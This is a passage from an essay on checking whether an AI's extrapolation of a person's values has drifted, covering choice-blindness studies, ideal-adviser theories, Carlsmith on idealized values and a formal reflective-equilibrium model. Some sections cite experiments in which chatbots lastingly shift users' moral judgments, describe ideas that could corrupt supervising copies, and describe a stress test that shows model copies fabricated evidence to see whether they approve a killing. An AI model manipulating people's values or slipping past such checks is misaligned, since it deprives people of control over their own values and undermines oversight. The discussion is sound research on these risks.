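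Tobia had tried to rule out this loose meaning by having Bart say that one person died and another now exists. Tobia also distinguishes several senses of identity, and is most interested in the one people use when assigning blame and responsibility. Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* compares "same person" with concepts that have two sets of criteria. For example, someone who runs experiments but doesn't care about the truth is a scientist in one sense but not in another. On this view, Phineas can be the same man in one sense but not in another.

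*One—but not the same* supports the objection. It revisits the Gage and brain-transplant experiments, using names and pronouns to track identity instead of the phrase "same person". With that wording, it reports no evidence that the direction of a moral change affected judgments of identity, or that losing one's conscience affected those judgments more than losing one's memories.

I think this weakens the studies more as evidence about identity than as a warning to a checker, who wants to know whether V40's values develop V0's, not whether V0 has survived. Resemblance alone doesn't explain Tobia's result either. A kind man and a cruel man differ by the same amount whichever came first, so people who judged only resemblance should give the same answer whether the man became kinder or crueler. Participants seem to mix resemblance with approval. A checker would probably learn more by asking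 which of V0's concerns V40 still acts on and which it has dropped.

### Defending answers they never gave

Specific questions help only if people can recognize their own values. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated current issues in Sweden. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to have agreed that the state should permit it. The researchers asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

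Participants caught slightly under half of the reversals. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to catch a reversal on an issue they had strong opinions about, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when they had marked the most extreme answer on the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general caught no more reversals than anyone else.

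Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. It doesn't show that the participants had no real opinions, and the researchers explained the trick before anyone could test whether the new opinions would last. Some people may have trusted what was on the paper more than their memory. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of domains, and that people may briefly come to prefer the option they were tricked into defending.

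But the effect has limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident about the reversed answers, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal.

These results matter for any check in which V0 approves a summary of V0's own values. If an AI system writes the summary and gets one value backwards, V0 may confirm the mistake, explain why it is right, and start to believe it, so the check itself could cause drift. It would be safer for V0 to write down an answer before seeing the summary, and for someone else to compare the two.

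### Underestimating future change

People also misjudge how much they will change in ordinary life, without any extrapolation of their values. In *The End of History Illusion*, published in 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers could compare what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

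The same gap would appear if people predicted their future change accurately but exaggerated how much they had already changed. For personality, the researchers compared the answers with a survey that had tested its participants twice, about ten years apart. Remembered change was closer to the measured change than predicted change was. They didn't make this comparison for values, which matter most here.

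If the illusion extends to values, V0 may see no need for a limit on drift, or may set one too low. Suppose V0 expects to move three points in a decade and allows five to be safe, but people like V0 usually move eight. The check will then flag changes that V0 would have gone through anyway. V0 could instead base the limit on what people ten years older report. That would give a better idea of how much change to expect, though not of which changes V0 should welcome.

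## Ideal advisers and who checks the checks

People misjudge how much they will change and can end up defending views they never held, so V0 may not be the best judge of a process that develops V0's values. Many philosophers would instead turn to an *ideal adviser*, an imaginary version of V0 who knows all the relevant facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning.

### Advice from a better-informed self

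Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist who wants a glass of milk. Milk would make him feel worse and water would make him feel better, so a Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want water. Railton argues more generally that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors in thinking or in choosing means to his ends.

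The wording "want himself to want" makes the ideal self an adviser, not a replacement. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 show why this matters with the example of going to the movies. Looking up when the film starts is good for you, but a fully informed you already knows and doesn't want to look. Similarly, an examiner who stops an extrapolation at stage k should ask Vk what V0 ought to want, not what Vk wants. A V40 with a refined palate might love expensive wine and still advise V0, who can't taste the difference, to save the money.

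The wine example comes from Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011). Shemmer doubts that knowledge alone makes a good adviser. If John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, he is thinking of himself, and V40 could likewise want things for V0 out of self-interest. Requiring V40 to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for V0, which is what Railton set out to define.

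### Whether V0 should listen

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information could turn someone into an adviser whose verdicts have no authority for the original person. Norlin's (1995) review of her article describes a person who freely points out friends' faults. To know how much this hurts them, the adviser must be able to empathize, which the actual person may be unable to do. The adviser's plea for tact may then matter no more to that person than a chocolate-obsessed twin's wishes would to someone who hates chocolate. Rosati also worried that so many changes might give the adviser repugnant traits.

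Sobel defends Railton by pointing out that people often welcome guidance toward things they don't yet want. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may be glad to hear that they would like it, and a visitor who asks locals about restaurants doesn't feel threatened by the new desires their answers may produce. In both cases, the person's own tastes respond to a more accurate picture of the options. The defense is convincing for ice cream, because the taster stays the same, but less convincing for the tactless friend, who would need a new emotional capacity before the advice had any appeal.

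Norlin suggests limiting the adviser to what the actual person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. A check based on this limit would exclude a stage's advice once that advice depended on something V0 could never grasp. This would protect V0 from incomprehensible advisers, but it would also keep the advice about tact from the tactless friend.

Beaulieu (1997) answers the related complaint that the full-information account identifies people with their present motives and leaves out the kind of person they hope to be. Beaulieu counts those hopes among the motives. A tactless person who wishes to be kinder then has a reason of their own to listen, much as Fred's hope to hate nobody counted against his plan to kill Steve. A record of V0's values should therefore include ideals as well as wants.

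Rosati had doubts about her own objection and allowed that the adviser needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the informed viewpoint addresses the concerns that made us seek it. V0 could write those concerns down before the process starts. If V0 wanted to learn how to be a better parent and V30 has lost interest in the question, V0 has much less reason to follow V30's advice, however much V30 knows.

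Shemmer considers a stricter rule, under which an adviser may give only advice that someone could in principle justify to the actual self, or at least to a person the actual self has good reason to trust. Suppose the adviser undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and wants the actual self to convert too. If the adviser can't explain why converting makes sense for someone who hasn't already done so, the recommendation is an imposition rather than advice.

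At stage k, an examiner using this rule would ask for reasons that someone V0 trusts could assess, even if V0 couldn't follow them. The examiner would hold back an unexplained conversion but not a difficult proof. Shemmer argues, however, that an account of well-being restricted in this way no longer fits our ordinary idea of what is good for someone. Callard's bored listener, for example, might come to love the quartet but be unable to justify that love to anyone who doesn't share it.

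### Too many lives for one adviser

In 1994, Sobel questioned whether anyone could be fully informed. He argued that we can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave us unable to experience another without bias. He used the example of an adviser who has to experience all the first kisses a person might have. After several, the adviser can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

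Rosati reached a similar conclusion. Someone can compare peach and licorice ice cream without becoming a different person. But as Norlin explains Rosati's argument, an adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be so changeable that they had no independent personality left with which to prefer either.

Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize his objections. Remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, and the procedure might drive the adviser insane. An adviser who has known perfection might also decide that V0 would be better off dead because V0 is so limited, as people might judge their own lives after an accident that damaged their minds. Even without amnesia, an informed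 person's outlook would change over time, so V0 would have many advisers who disagreed.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply by proposing a parliament, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI system simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times along different paths, some of whom vote and trade with one another. No member has to hold every experience. The parliament might still be prejudiced against V0's limited life, and its members could misjudge lives they hadn't lived. If most paths led to insanity, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

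Muehlhauser and crazy88 think a parliament could be useful despite these flaws, because it only has to inform an AI system well enough for a good outcome, not define what is valuable. The same is true of a checker. Ten versions of V20 provide more evidence than one, and disagreement among them shows where the result is fragile. But if nine have drifted in the same direction, they will outvote the tenth, so the checker should compare their reasons with V0's concerns instead of just counting votes.

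### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith argues that a fully informed adviser would be closer to a god than to an ordinary person who had learned more, though philosophers often write as if it would be the latter. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of complex patterns of light that bounce around tiny mirrored machines and compute something Carlsmith has no concept for.

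Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe gravely warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have gone "off the rails", or he may see something precious that Carlsmith can't. Yudkowsky's measure of distance would reduce galaxy Joe's influence in either case, without showing which is true.

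Checking for drift would be easy with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is stored in a particular slot in its program. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent, stop at any stage and read the slot to see whether the goal had changed. Humans have no such slot, and Carlsmith describes their beliefs, values and habits of thought as a jumbled mess that idealization has to make coherent. If idealizing subjectivism is right, there is no finished set of earlier values for a checker to compare with the result.

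### Where a standard could come from

One possibility is a privileged procedure, one that is right whatever the person thinks of it. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. It would correct Alfred, who mistook a robot for a puppy. But a fully informed person would still need a way to choose between two things they want for their own sake, and to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. They could borrow standards that work in science, such as a preference for simple theories, but Carlsmith asks why simplicity should matter where there is no independent truth for a simple theory to match.

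Carlsmith also wonders why full information should give the resulting being any authority over the original. A dog or an ant could also become all-knowing with enough added to its mind, but few people would consult the all-knowing version of a dog about whether to put the original dog down.

A privileged procedure may also leave the order of events open. In Carlsmith's everyday example of this path dependence, you meet Suzy, an admirer of the Stoics, and follow her to Delaware for her medical training, where you take up Seneca and make libertarian friends. Even two versions of you who read all the same books might end up with different values, because what they read first may affect how they judge what they read later. Someone who starts with Seneca, for example, may find a later defense of ambition shallow.

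A checker can test for path dependence at stage k by running the process again with the same material in a different order. If the two versions of V20 disagree, the order mattered, but the test doesn't show which version has drifted, if either has.

Another option is to run whatever procedure V0 actually endorses. But V0 may be torn about procedures too, and using V0's favorite procedure to settle this is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it. V0's choice might also depend on irrelevant factors, such as the weather or what V0 ate for breakfast. Carlsmith asks why views about procedure should outrank everything else V0 cares about. If Harriet has a sadistic desire to see her co-worker fail and also wishes she didn't have it, both are desires, so something more has to explain why the second should win.

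Treating V0's views about procedure as final would also put those views beyond criticism. Some people would choose a procedure that locks in their errors early, and others would happily stare at a pattern that reprograms them. Carlsmith points out that people don't treat their methods as final. If a method you trust implies that you should give up something you cherish, you can count that as a reason to doubt the method. This is a good reason to check partway, since V0 may approve a procedure at the outset and change their mind after seeing what it has done by stage k.

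The remaining possibility is to use the procedure that V0 would choose after idealization, but this is circular unless we already know how to idealize V0. Looking for a procedure that anyone who went through it would choose doesn't solve the problem, because far too many procedures meet this condition, including the brainwashing that produces paperclip lovers. V20's approval therefore can't show which procedure V0 should have used.

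### A supervisor for every supervisor

Any check can contain a mistake. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as what he would want after ten copies of him had thought for a thousand years. The copies could not take any step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He immediately asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another level of checking. He pictures an army of ghostly copies of himself who can never move because there is always another supervisor to wait for.

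Carlsmith is discussing what could *define* value, not what someone with limited resources should do. In practice, a checker can stop when further checks add little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of mistakes come from blind spots shared by all copies of V0, and that each check by a copy catches none of these but 90 percent of the others. One check leaves 14.5 percent of mistakes undetected, two leave about 6 percent, and three leave about 5.1 percent. More copies will never bring this below 5 percent, so after the second or third check it would be better to find a different kind of checker.

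A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed a way to investigate dangerous ideas with copies. A supervisor sends many explorers into a locked room to pursue a risky line of thought. The explorers write down their conclusion, but the supervisor reads it only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while denying that they met an idea that could corrupt its readers. If each explorer had an independent 10 percent chance of recognizing such an idea, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one of twenty would recognize it. But if the idea converts everyone who meets it, all twenty will sincerely call it an insight and pass the test.

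### Insight and mind-hacking

If no one can be sure what the right result looks like, we can examine the process instead. The test Carlsmith discusses for telling insight from "mind-hacking" is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. This test is easiest to justify where there are facts to get wrong. An orator who could convince you that two plus two is five is an unreliable guide to arithmetic. But if there is no independent truth about values, we can't object that the orator's methods fail to track it. The objection has to rest on something else, perhaps V0's own wish not to be so easy to steer.

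Some AI systems already give reason to apply this test. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group talked to a chatbot that aimed to make their moral judgments stricter, another talked to one that aimed to make them more lenient, and a third served as a control. The shifts were still there 14 days later. A method that can move people either way is suspect, but a good teacher might also do this by using sound arguments for each side. With simulated people, a checker could swap in a bad argument for the *same* conclusion. If copies of V19 became V20 just as readily, the quality of the original argument probably had little to do with the change.

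Both versions of the test are too narrow, because some suspicious influences work only through their particular content. One example is the novel that turns altruists into egoists, and another is Carlsmith's case of machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in the machines come to regard that bliss as the highest good, because their brains receive a very strong reward, though one no different in kind from the rewards of travel or romantic love. They may have become addicted, or they may have discovered how good the experience is. No other message would have had the same effect, and a checker has no argument to replace with a worse one.

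The timing of a check also matters. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that after people used a language model as a thinking partner, their stated priorities shifted toward personal concerns, even though the conversation didn't name any values or push them in a particular direction. The shift occurred with all three systems tested but had receded by the next task. An examiner who questions V20 right after a session could mistake a passing influence for drift. Waiting two weeks would help prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't make the more lasting changes caused by the chatbots legitimate.

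*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a process check to real conversations with language models. Under its criteria, a change isn't distortion if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. The criteria also exclude cases where the AI helps someone express a value they already held, or where the user regrets an action but not the values behind it. These distinctions are sensible, but requiring the new view to feel authentic brings back self-ratification, since a new egoist who has thought carefully about the novel would probably pass.

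### Changes that a person can steer

The AI researcher Nora Ammann suggests looking at how much control the person had over the change in their values. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) first argues that people's values actually change, rather than merely unfolding from hidden values they always had. She distinguishes replacing a value, adding a new one and refining an old one. An example of refining is Clara, who used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

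Clara could have refined her idea of honesty differently, perhaps by deciding which white lies are acceptable. Ammann treats the possibility of having developed differently as a mark of genuine change. Likewise, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist or come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. If this is right, several versions of V20 may be faithful to V0's values, and a checker who finds two that disagree needn't reject either.

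In her workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. She judges legitimacy by how a change came about, not by whether the new value is good. Her examples all involve jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, goes to jazz concerts for weeks and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercion to make its members love jazz. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it.

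Daniel chose the process and could have stopped, slowed down or changed direction at any time. The cult took most of that freedom away from Elsa. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing, so their case is mixed. Ammann presents this standard of self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account.

Ammann's standard gives a checker something concrete to test at stage k. The checker can give V20 a real chance to pause or turn back and see whether anything interferes. One of Ammann's readers objected that some good changes don't allow this, just as it can be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. Ammann accepts that her standard will rule out some changes people would have welcomed, but she thinks giving it up would risk much worse.

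Gandhi is a harder case for it. He is free to stop before the sixth pill, but because of the first five, he doesn't want to. A checker would need to know whether V0, and not only V20, would have used the chance to turn back.

The other half of Ammann's concern applies to the checkers. An AI system that paused every process V0 found disturbing would protect V0 from the cult, but it would also keep the prejudiced man as he was. Stopping at stage k affects a person's values too, and a checker has to justify stopping as much as continuing.

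### Small steps, and when to choose

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it was a useful guide for people too busy avoiding catastrophe or competing with one another to work out their values directly. They could hand the problem to versions of themselves who didn't face those dangers, and trust those versions to decide how to idealize further. Christiano suggested "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next" to avoid choosing an arbitrary process that approves of itself.

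Gandhi's pills fit that description, so approval at each step can't be enough. But Christiano expected this method to lose its value after a few steps, once it had fixed the most urgent and obvious problems and people faced hard questions about which idealizations are best. He also warned that even simple steps depend on values, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. The early steps of a group's deliberation can similarly change who holds power.

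Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable process to defer to, including on how to continue idealizing. This suggests that a checker should trust early repairs more than later choices between ideals. If V1 has slept properly and V2 has escaped a threat, V0 probably has little to fear from either change. If V3 must then choose between ambition and family, the checker should consult V0 first, because V4 will ratify V3's choice. The checker should also check whether the extra sleep mainly gave the person more energy for ambition.

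Carlsmith considers the hope that different procedures will converge, so that neither the order of events nor the choice of method matters much. Agreement among many versions of V20 would be some evidence for this. But he also raises the possibility of an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All the runs would then agree even though they had all drifted.

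If the runs don't converge, we may be able to tolerate some disagreement. Carlsmith thinks few of his idealized selves would want to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If all the plausible ones reject torturing cats, he can conclude that torturing cats would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about galaxy Joe's patterns of light. A checker could similarly reject whatever nearly every version of V20 rejects and leave V0 to consider the rest. But the result depends on which selves count as plausible. If a checker excludes the brick-eater just for wanting to eat bricks, it is already using a standard of value that the exercise was meant to supply.

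Carlsmith concludes that at some point the person has to choose. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, even if every procedure leads to it: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." He treats idealized selves as possible advisers, and imagines a ghost of himself who can travel anywhere and observe everything but is not much smarter than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal. If it built a civilization of copies that grew steadily stranger, he would still want to know where they ended up, but would feel less and less inclined to defer to them.

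On this view, an examiner at stage k can tell V0 how V20 came about, what V20 wants and which alternatives other runs produced. V0 still has to decide how much authority to give V20, and no further check can make that decision. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary. One reader objected that nobody chooses advisers from a neutral position, since the same accidents produced both the advisers and the chooser. A prejudiced V0 is therefore as free to dismiss a tolerant V20 as Carlsmith's friend is to reject Voldemort.

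## A computer model of reflective equilibrium that scores faithfulness to the starting views

Anyone deciding how much authority to give a later self could use a measure of how far that self's views have moved from the original ones. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) provides one by turning reflective equilibrium into a procedure that a computer can run and anyone can inspect at each step. The paper is about philosophical method rather than AI, but *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) likens the repeated reflection in Yudkowsky's proposal to Rawls's method. The model shows what one equilibrium process does to a person's starting views, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's question about which process to use.

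The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, each paired with its negation, and a fixed set of valid arguments that link them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but they may contradict themselves less obviously, for example by accepting an argument's premises and denying its conclusion. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

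The person then holds their commitments fixed and chooses the best theory, before holding that theory fixed and choosing the best commitments. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything.

### What the formula rewards

"Best" means having the highest total score on three measures. *Account* is how well the theory and the commitments match. *Systematicity* is how much the theory covers with few principles. *Faithfulness* is how many of the initial commitments the person still holds. With the default weights, the total is:

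Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Each measure is 1 minus the square of a fraction. For faithfulness, the fraction is the number of initial commitments that the person now denies or has stopped holding, divided by the number of sentences on the list (a sentence and its negation count once). New commitments don't lower the score. With seven sentences, losing one initial commitment gives a faithfulness of 1 − (1/7)², or 0.980. Losing two gives 0.918 and losing three gives 0.816, so each further loss lowers the score by more than the one before.

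The model scores account similarly. It counts one point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the person hasn't accepted. For systematicity, the fraction is the number of principles beyond the first divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.

The faithfulness score always compares a person's current commitments with their initial ones, so the process has an anchored check built in. Someone who gives up one view in each of two revisions scores 0.980 after the first and 0.918 after the second. If the score compared each stage with the previous one instead, they would score 0.980 both times.

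### A person with five commitments

One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples shows this at work. They use letters for the sentences, so the content here is invented. A person starts with five commitments:

- Declare all your income to the tax office.
- Tell a friend who asks that their novel is bad.
- Never spread cruel lies.
- Comfort a dying man with a lie.
- Visit a lonely neighbor.

The list also contains two general principles that the person hasn't considered. "Never deceive anyone" implies the first three commitments and rules out the comforting lie. "Always spare people pain" implies the last three and rules out criticizing the novel. No consistent theory can include both principles.

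With the default weights, the person first adopts a theory with two principles: spare people pain, and declare your income. They then bring their commitments into line with the theory by deciding that it would be wrong to criticize the novel. Next they drop the principle about declaring income, because a theory with one principle is simpler. Finally, they give up their commitment to declaring their income, since the theory no longer supports it, and nothing changes after that.

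The table gives faithfulness after each revision for four different weights on faithfulness. The other two weights keep their original proportion to each other.

| After revising | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 (default) | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Theory | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Commitments | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
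| Theory again | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Commitments again | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

At its default weight, faithfulness makes no difference to where the person ends up here, but it comes close. Giving up the commitment about taxes adds 0.0071 to the total score through account and subtracts 0.0061 through faithfulness. If the weight on faithfulness were above about 0.115, the person would go on declaring their income, even though none of their principles required it.

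At 0.3, they also keep telling friends the truth about bad novels, even though they accept a principle that forbids it. The heavier weight on faithfulness to the starting views prevents drift by leaving this contradiction unresolved.

The default weight on faithfulness does matter when more of the initial commitments conflict with the theory. Suppose a person has settled on a theory that fits everything they believe except three of their initial commitments. With no weight on faithfulness, they give up all three. With the default weight, they give up two and keep one, because giving up the third would lower the overall score more than keeping a commitment that doesn't fit the theory.

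The person could also have become someone quite different, because at the first revision "Never deceive anyone" together with "Visit a lonely neighbor" scores just as well as the theory they adopted, and the model picks between the two at random. The other choice leads to a person who declares their income and criticizes the novel, but won't lie to the dying man and no longer feels bound to visit the neighbor. This person's faithfulness is also 0.918, so the score can't be used to tell which of the two people better develops the original person's values.

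The score misses other differences too. New commitments don't lower it, so a late stage could keep all five original ones, add a duty to protect rocks, and score a perfect 1. Someone who is now unsure about a commitment scores the same as someone who now believes the opposite. Every commitment counts equally, so giving up a lifelong ideal lowers the score only as much as giving up a view about tax forms. Beisbart and colleagues say that giving some commitments more weight would be easy, and that they left this out to keep the model simple.

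The score also depends on the length of the list. A person who abandons all five commitments scores 0.49 on a list of seven sentences but 0.99 on a list of fifty. A checker therefore shouldn't use the same limit, such as 0.9, for every list. It would be safer to report which initial commitments the person abandoned and what share of the initial commitments they made up.

### How often the process settles, and where

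Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always reaches a stable point. No revision can lower the total score, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the score can't go on rising forever.

A stable point isn't always the best one, because the person never revises theory and commitments at the same time. In 500 simulated runs with random initial commitments, 95 percent ended at a state with the highest possible score. Three quarters of those were *full* equilibria, in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. When Beisbart and colleagues instead varied the weights at random in another 500 runs, 88 percent ended at a highest-scoring state, and 65 percent of those were full equilibria.

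These are good results for a search procedure, but "best" here means scoring highest on the formula, which normally gives faithfulness a tenth of the weight. The results don't show that 95 percent of the simulated people ended with a faithful version of their original views.

Later simulations with the same model tested whether different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. They used 26,000 set-ups, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. About half the set-ups led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 percent of those led to only one. But when two random starting points on the same topic each led to a single full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same only 27 percent of the time.

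The process did bring people closer together. At the start, 7 percent of the pairs could have combined their commitments without contradiction, and 31 percent could at the end. Further simulations tried every possible starting point on each of 30 small topics. The median topic had 870 starting points that led to full equilibria, but only 22 different end points. Armstrong might take this reduction as a sign that the process matters more than the person. But the end points still varied enough that, on every topic, each sentence on the list was accepted in some equilibrium and denied in another.

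Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) reported less encouraging results from a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every individual in the model was guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

### Whether equilibrium only tidies up prejudice

An old objection to reflective equilibrium is that it makes a person's biases consistent without making them more justified. Another of Beisbart and colleagues' examples shows how this could happen. A person starts with four commitments. Three follow from a single principle, and the fourth conflicts with one of those three. The process adopts the principle and drops the fourth commitment.

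Suppose the three views are prejudices against some group, and the fourth is an uneasy sense that a neighbor from that group deserves equal treatment. The process removes the fourth view and scores 0.980 for faithfulness. With three humane commitments and one prejudice, it would remove the prejudice and score 0.980 again. The process favors whichever views fit together, and the score depends only on how many are removed.

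Brandt, among others, objected that the method is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested the reply on 11,250 set-ups by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the fewest principles that generate the initial commitments and then accepts whatever follows from them. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random.

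With one set of weights, the model moved further from the initial views than the first procedure did, and preserved fewer inconsistencies than the second. With another set, it did worse on both counts. The weights that worked well strongly favored account and systematicity. Freivogel treats distance from the initial views as a sign that the method isn't too conservative, while someone checking for drift would see it as a warning. Neither interpretation can be right in general, since the distance doesn't show whether the lost commitments were prejudices.

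Philosophers who defend the method usually rely on its wide version to deal with prejudice. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) explains how this works, following Rawls and Norman Daniels. The person first sets aside intuitions formed in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. They then fit the remaining intuitions, called *considered judgments*, to moral principles and, in the wide version, to *background theories*. Daniels requires these theories to have support that is largely independent of the moral views they are used to test. Otherwise a prejudiced person could defend their judgments with a theory they accept only because of those judgments.

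The prejudiced man from earlier would then have to reconcile his views with evidence about the people he dislikes. Filtering also affects what faithfulness is measured against, because it determines which commitments count as initial. If the filter removes his hostility before the process starts, the faithfulness score will not reflect that loss. A checker would therefore also need the unfiltered list of commitments.

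Beisbart and colleagues' model is narrow, but they suggest two ways to widen it. The first is to add arguments that are valid only given some background theory. These would limit the choice of theory, but the model could still keep a commitment that the facts contradict if faithfulness had a heavy weight. The second is to add a fixed background theory that the person's own theory, their commitments or both must not contradict. If this rule covered commitments, facts could overrule them however heavily faithfulness was weighted.

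There must still be some reason to respect the initial commitments. Beisbart and colleagues mention that these commitments may have some credibility of their own, and that moving too far from them would change the subject. Value extrapolation adds another reason, since it is supposed to find out what *this* person would value.

### An argument against many values at once

*Evolutionary debunking arguments* are a hard test for any such process because they cast doubt on a large part of a person's values at once. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists six judgments that people in most cultures share, including that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should treat people well if they have treated us well, and that we have reason to do what would help us survive. Natural selection explains why these judgments are common, since creatures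 inclined to the opposite ones would have left fewer descendants.

Street argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks moral truths are independent of our attitudes. If natural selection had nothing to do with those truths, most of our values are probably mistaken. The alternative is that it favored ancestors who could perceive them, which Street thinks is a poor scientific claim.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the logic with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

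Beisbart and colleagues' model cannot represent this discovery. A person in the model accepts a sentence, denies it or takes no position, and nothing records how good their grounds are. The argument also undermines one reason for the anchor, because it implies that the initial commitments are not credible, but it does not affect the other reasons. A father who learns why he favors his own children still favors them, and a process that dropped this concern would no longer be developing his values.

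Someone who thinks values depend on our attitudes can therefore be less troubled by the evolutionary story, and Street recommends such a view. But Dale and Saad point out that this view doesn't protect every value. Suppose a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, and also that what is right for them is whatever they would believe is right after fully informed reflection. If learning the evolutionary origin of their belief about wasting food would make them give it up on reflection, that belief is mistaken by their own standard.

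The formula would produce an odd compromise when a person faces a debunking argument. Suppose they have adopted a theory that supports none of Street's six judgments but fits everything else they believe. They give up all six judgments if faithfulness has no weight, five at the default weight, and three at a weight of 0.3. Nothing in the model favors keeping any particular three, so the selection is random. But the person should give up all six if the argument is good, since it applies equally to each, and none if it is bad.

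*Local* debunking arguments target a particular group of values, such as the view that animals matter less than people, while *global* ones target all of morality. Dale and Saad worry that an AI system might respond acceptably to any single argument and still go wrong after a series of them. It might first accept that human contempt for animals comes from tribal instincts, and then reject the special importance of friends and family because that has the same source. A score that always compares against the starting values would show the accumulated loss, but it would also count the lost contempt for animals as part of that loss.

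Dale and Saad recommend that powerful AI systems err toward changing their values too little in response to such arguments. An AI that changes too little can be corrected later, but one that changes too much could do irreversible harm. This is a good reason to weight faithfulness heavily where a mistake could be catastrophic and people can still revisit the decision. It is a weaker reason in the case of the contented slaveholder, because other people suffer until his values are corrected.

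They also propose a test that doesn't depend on a distance score. Developers would train three copies of a language model to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. They would then show all three fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin that discredits it, and ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The killing would need unanimous support, so the system would pass if any copy refused. The different outlooks are meant to keep the copies from all failing on the same argument, but this is less likely to work with three copies of one model than with three systems trained differently.

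### From the formula to language models

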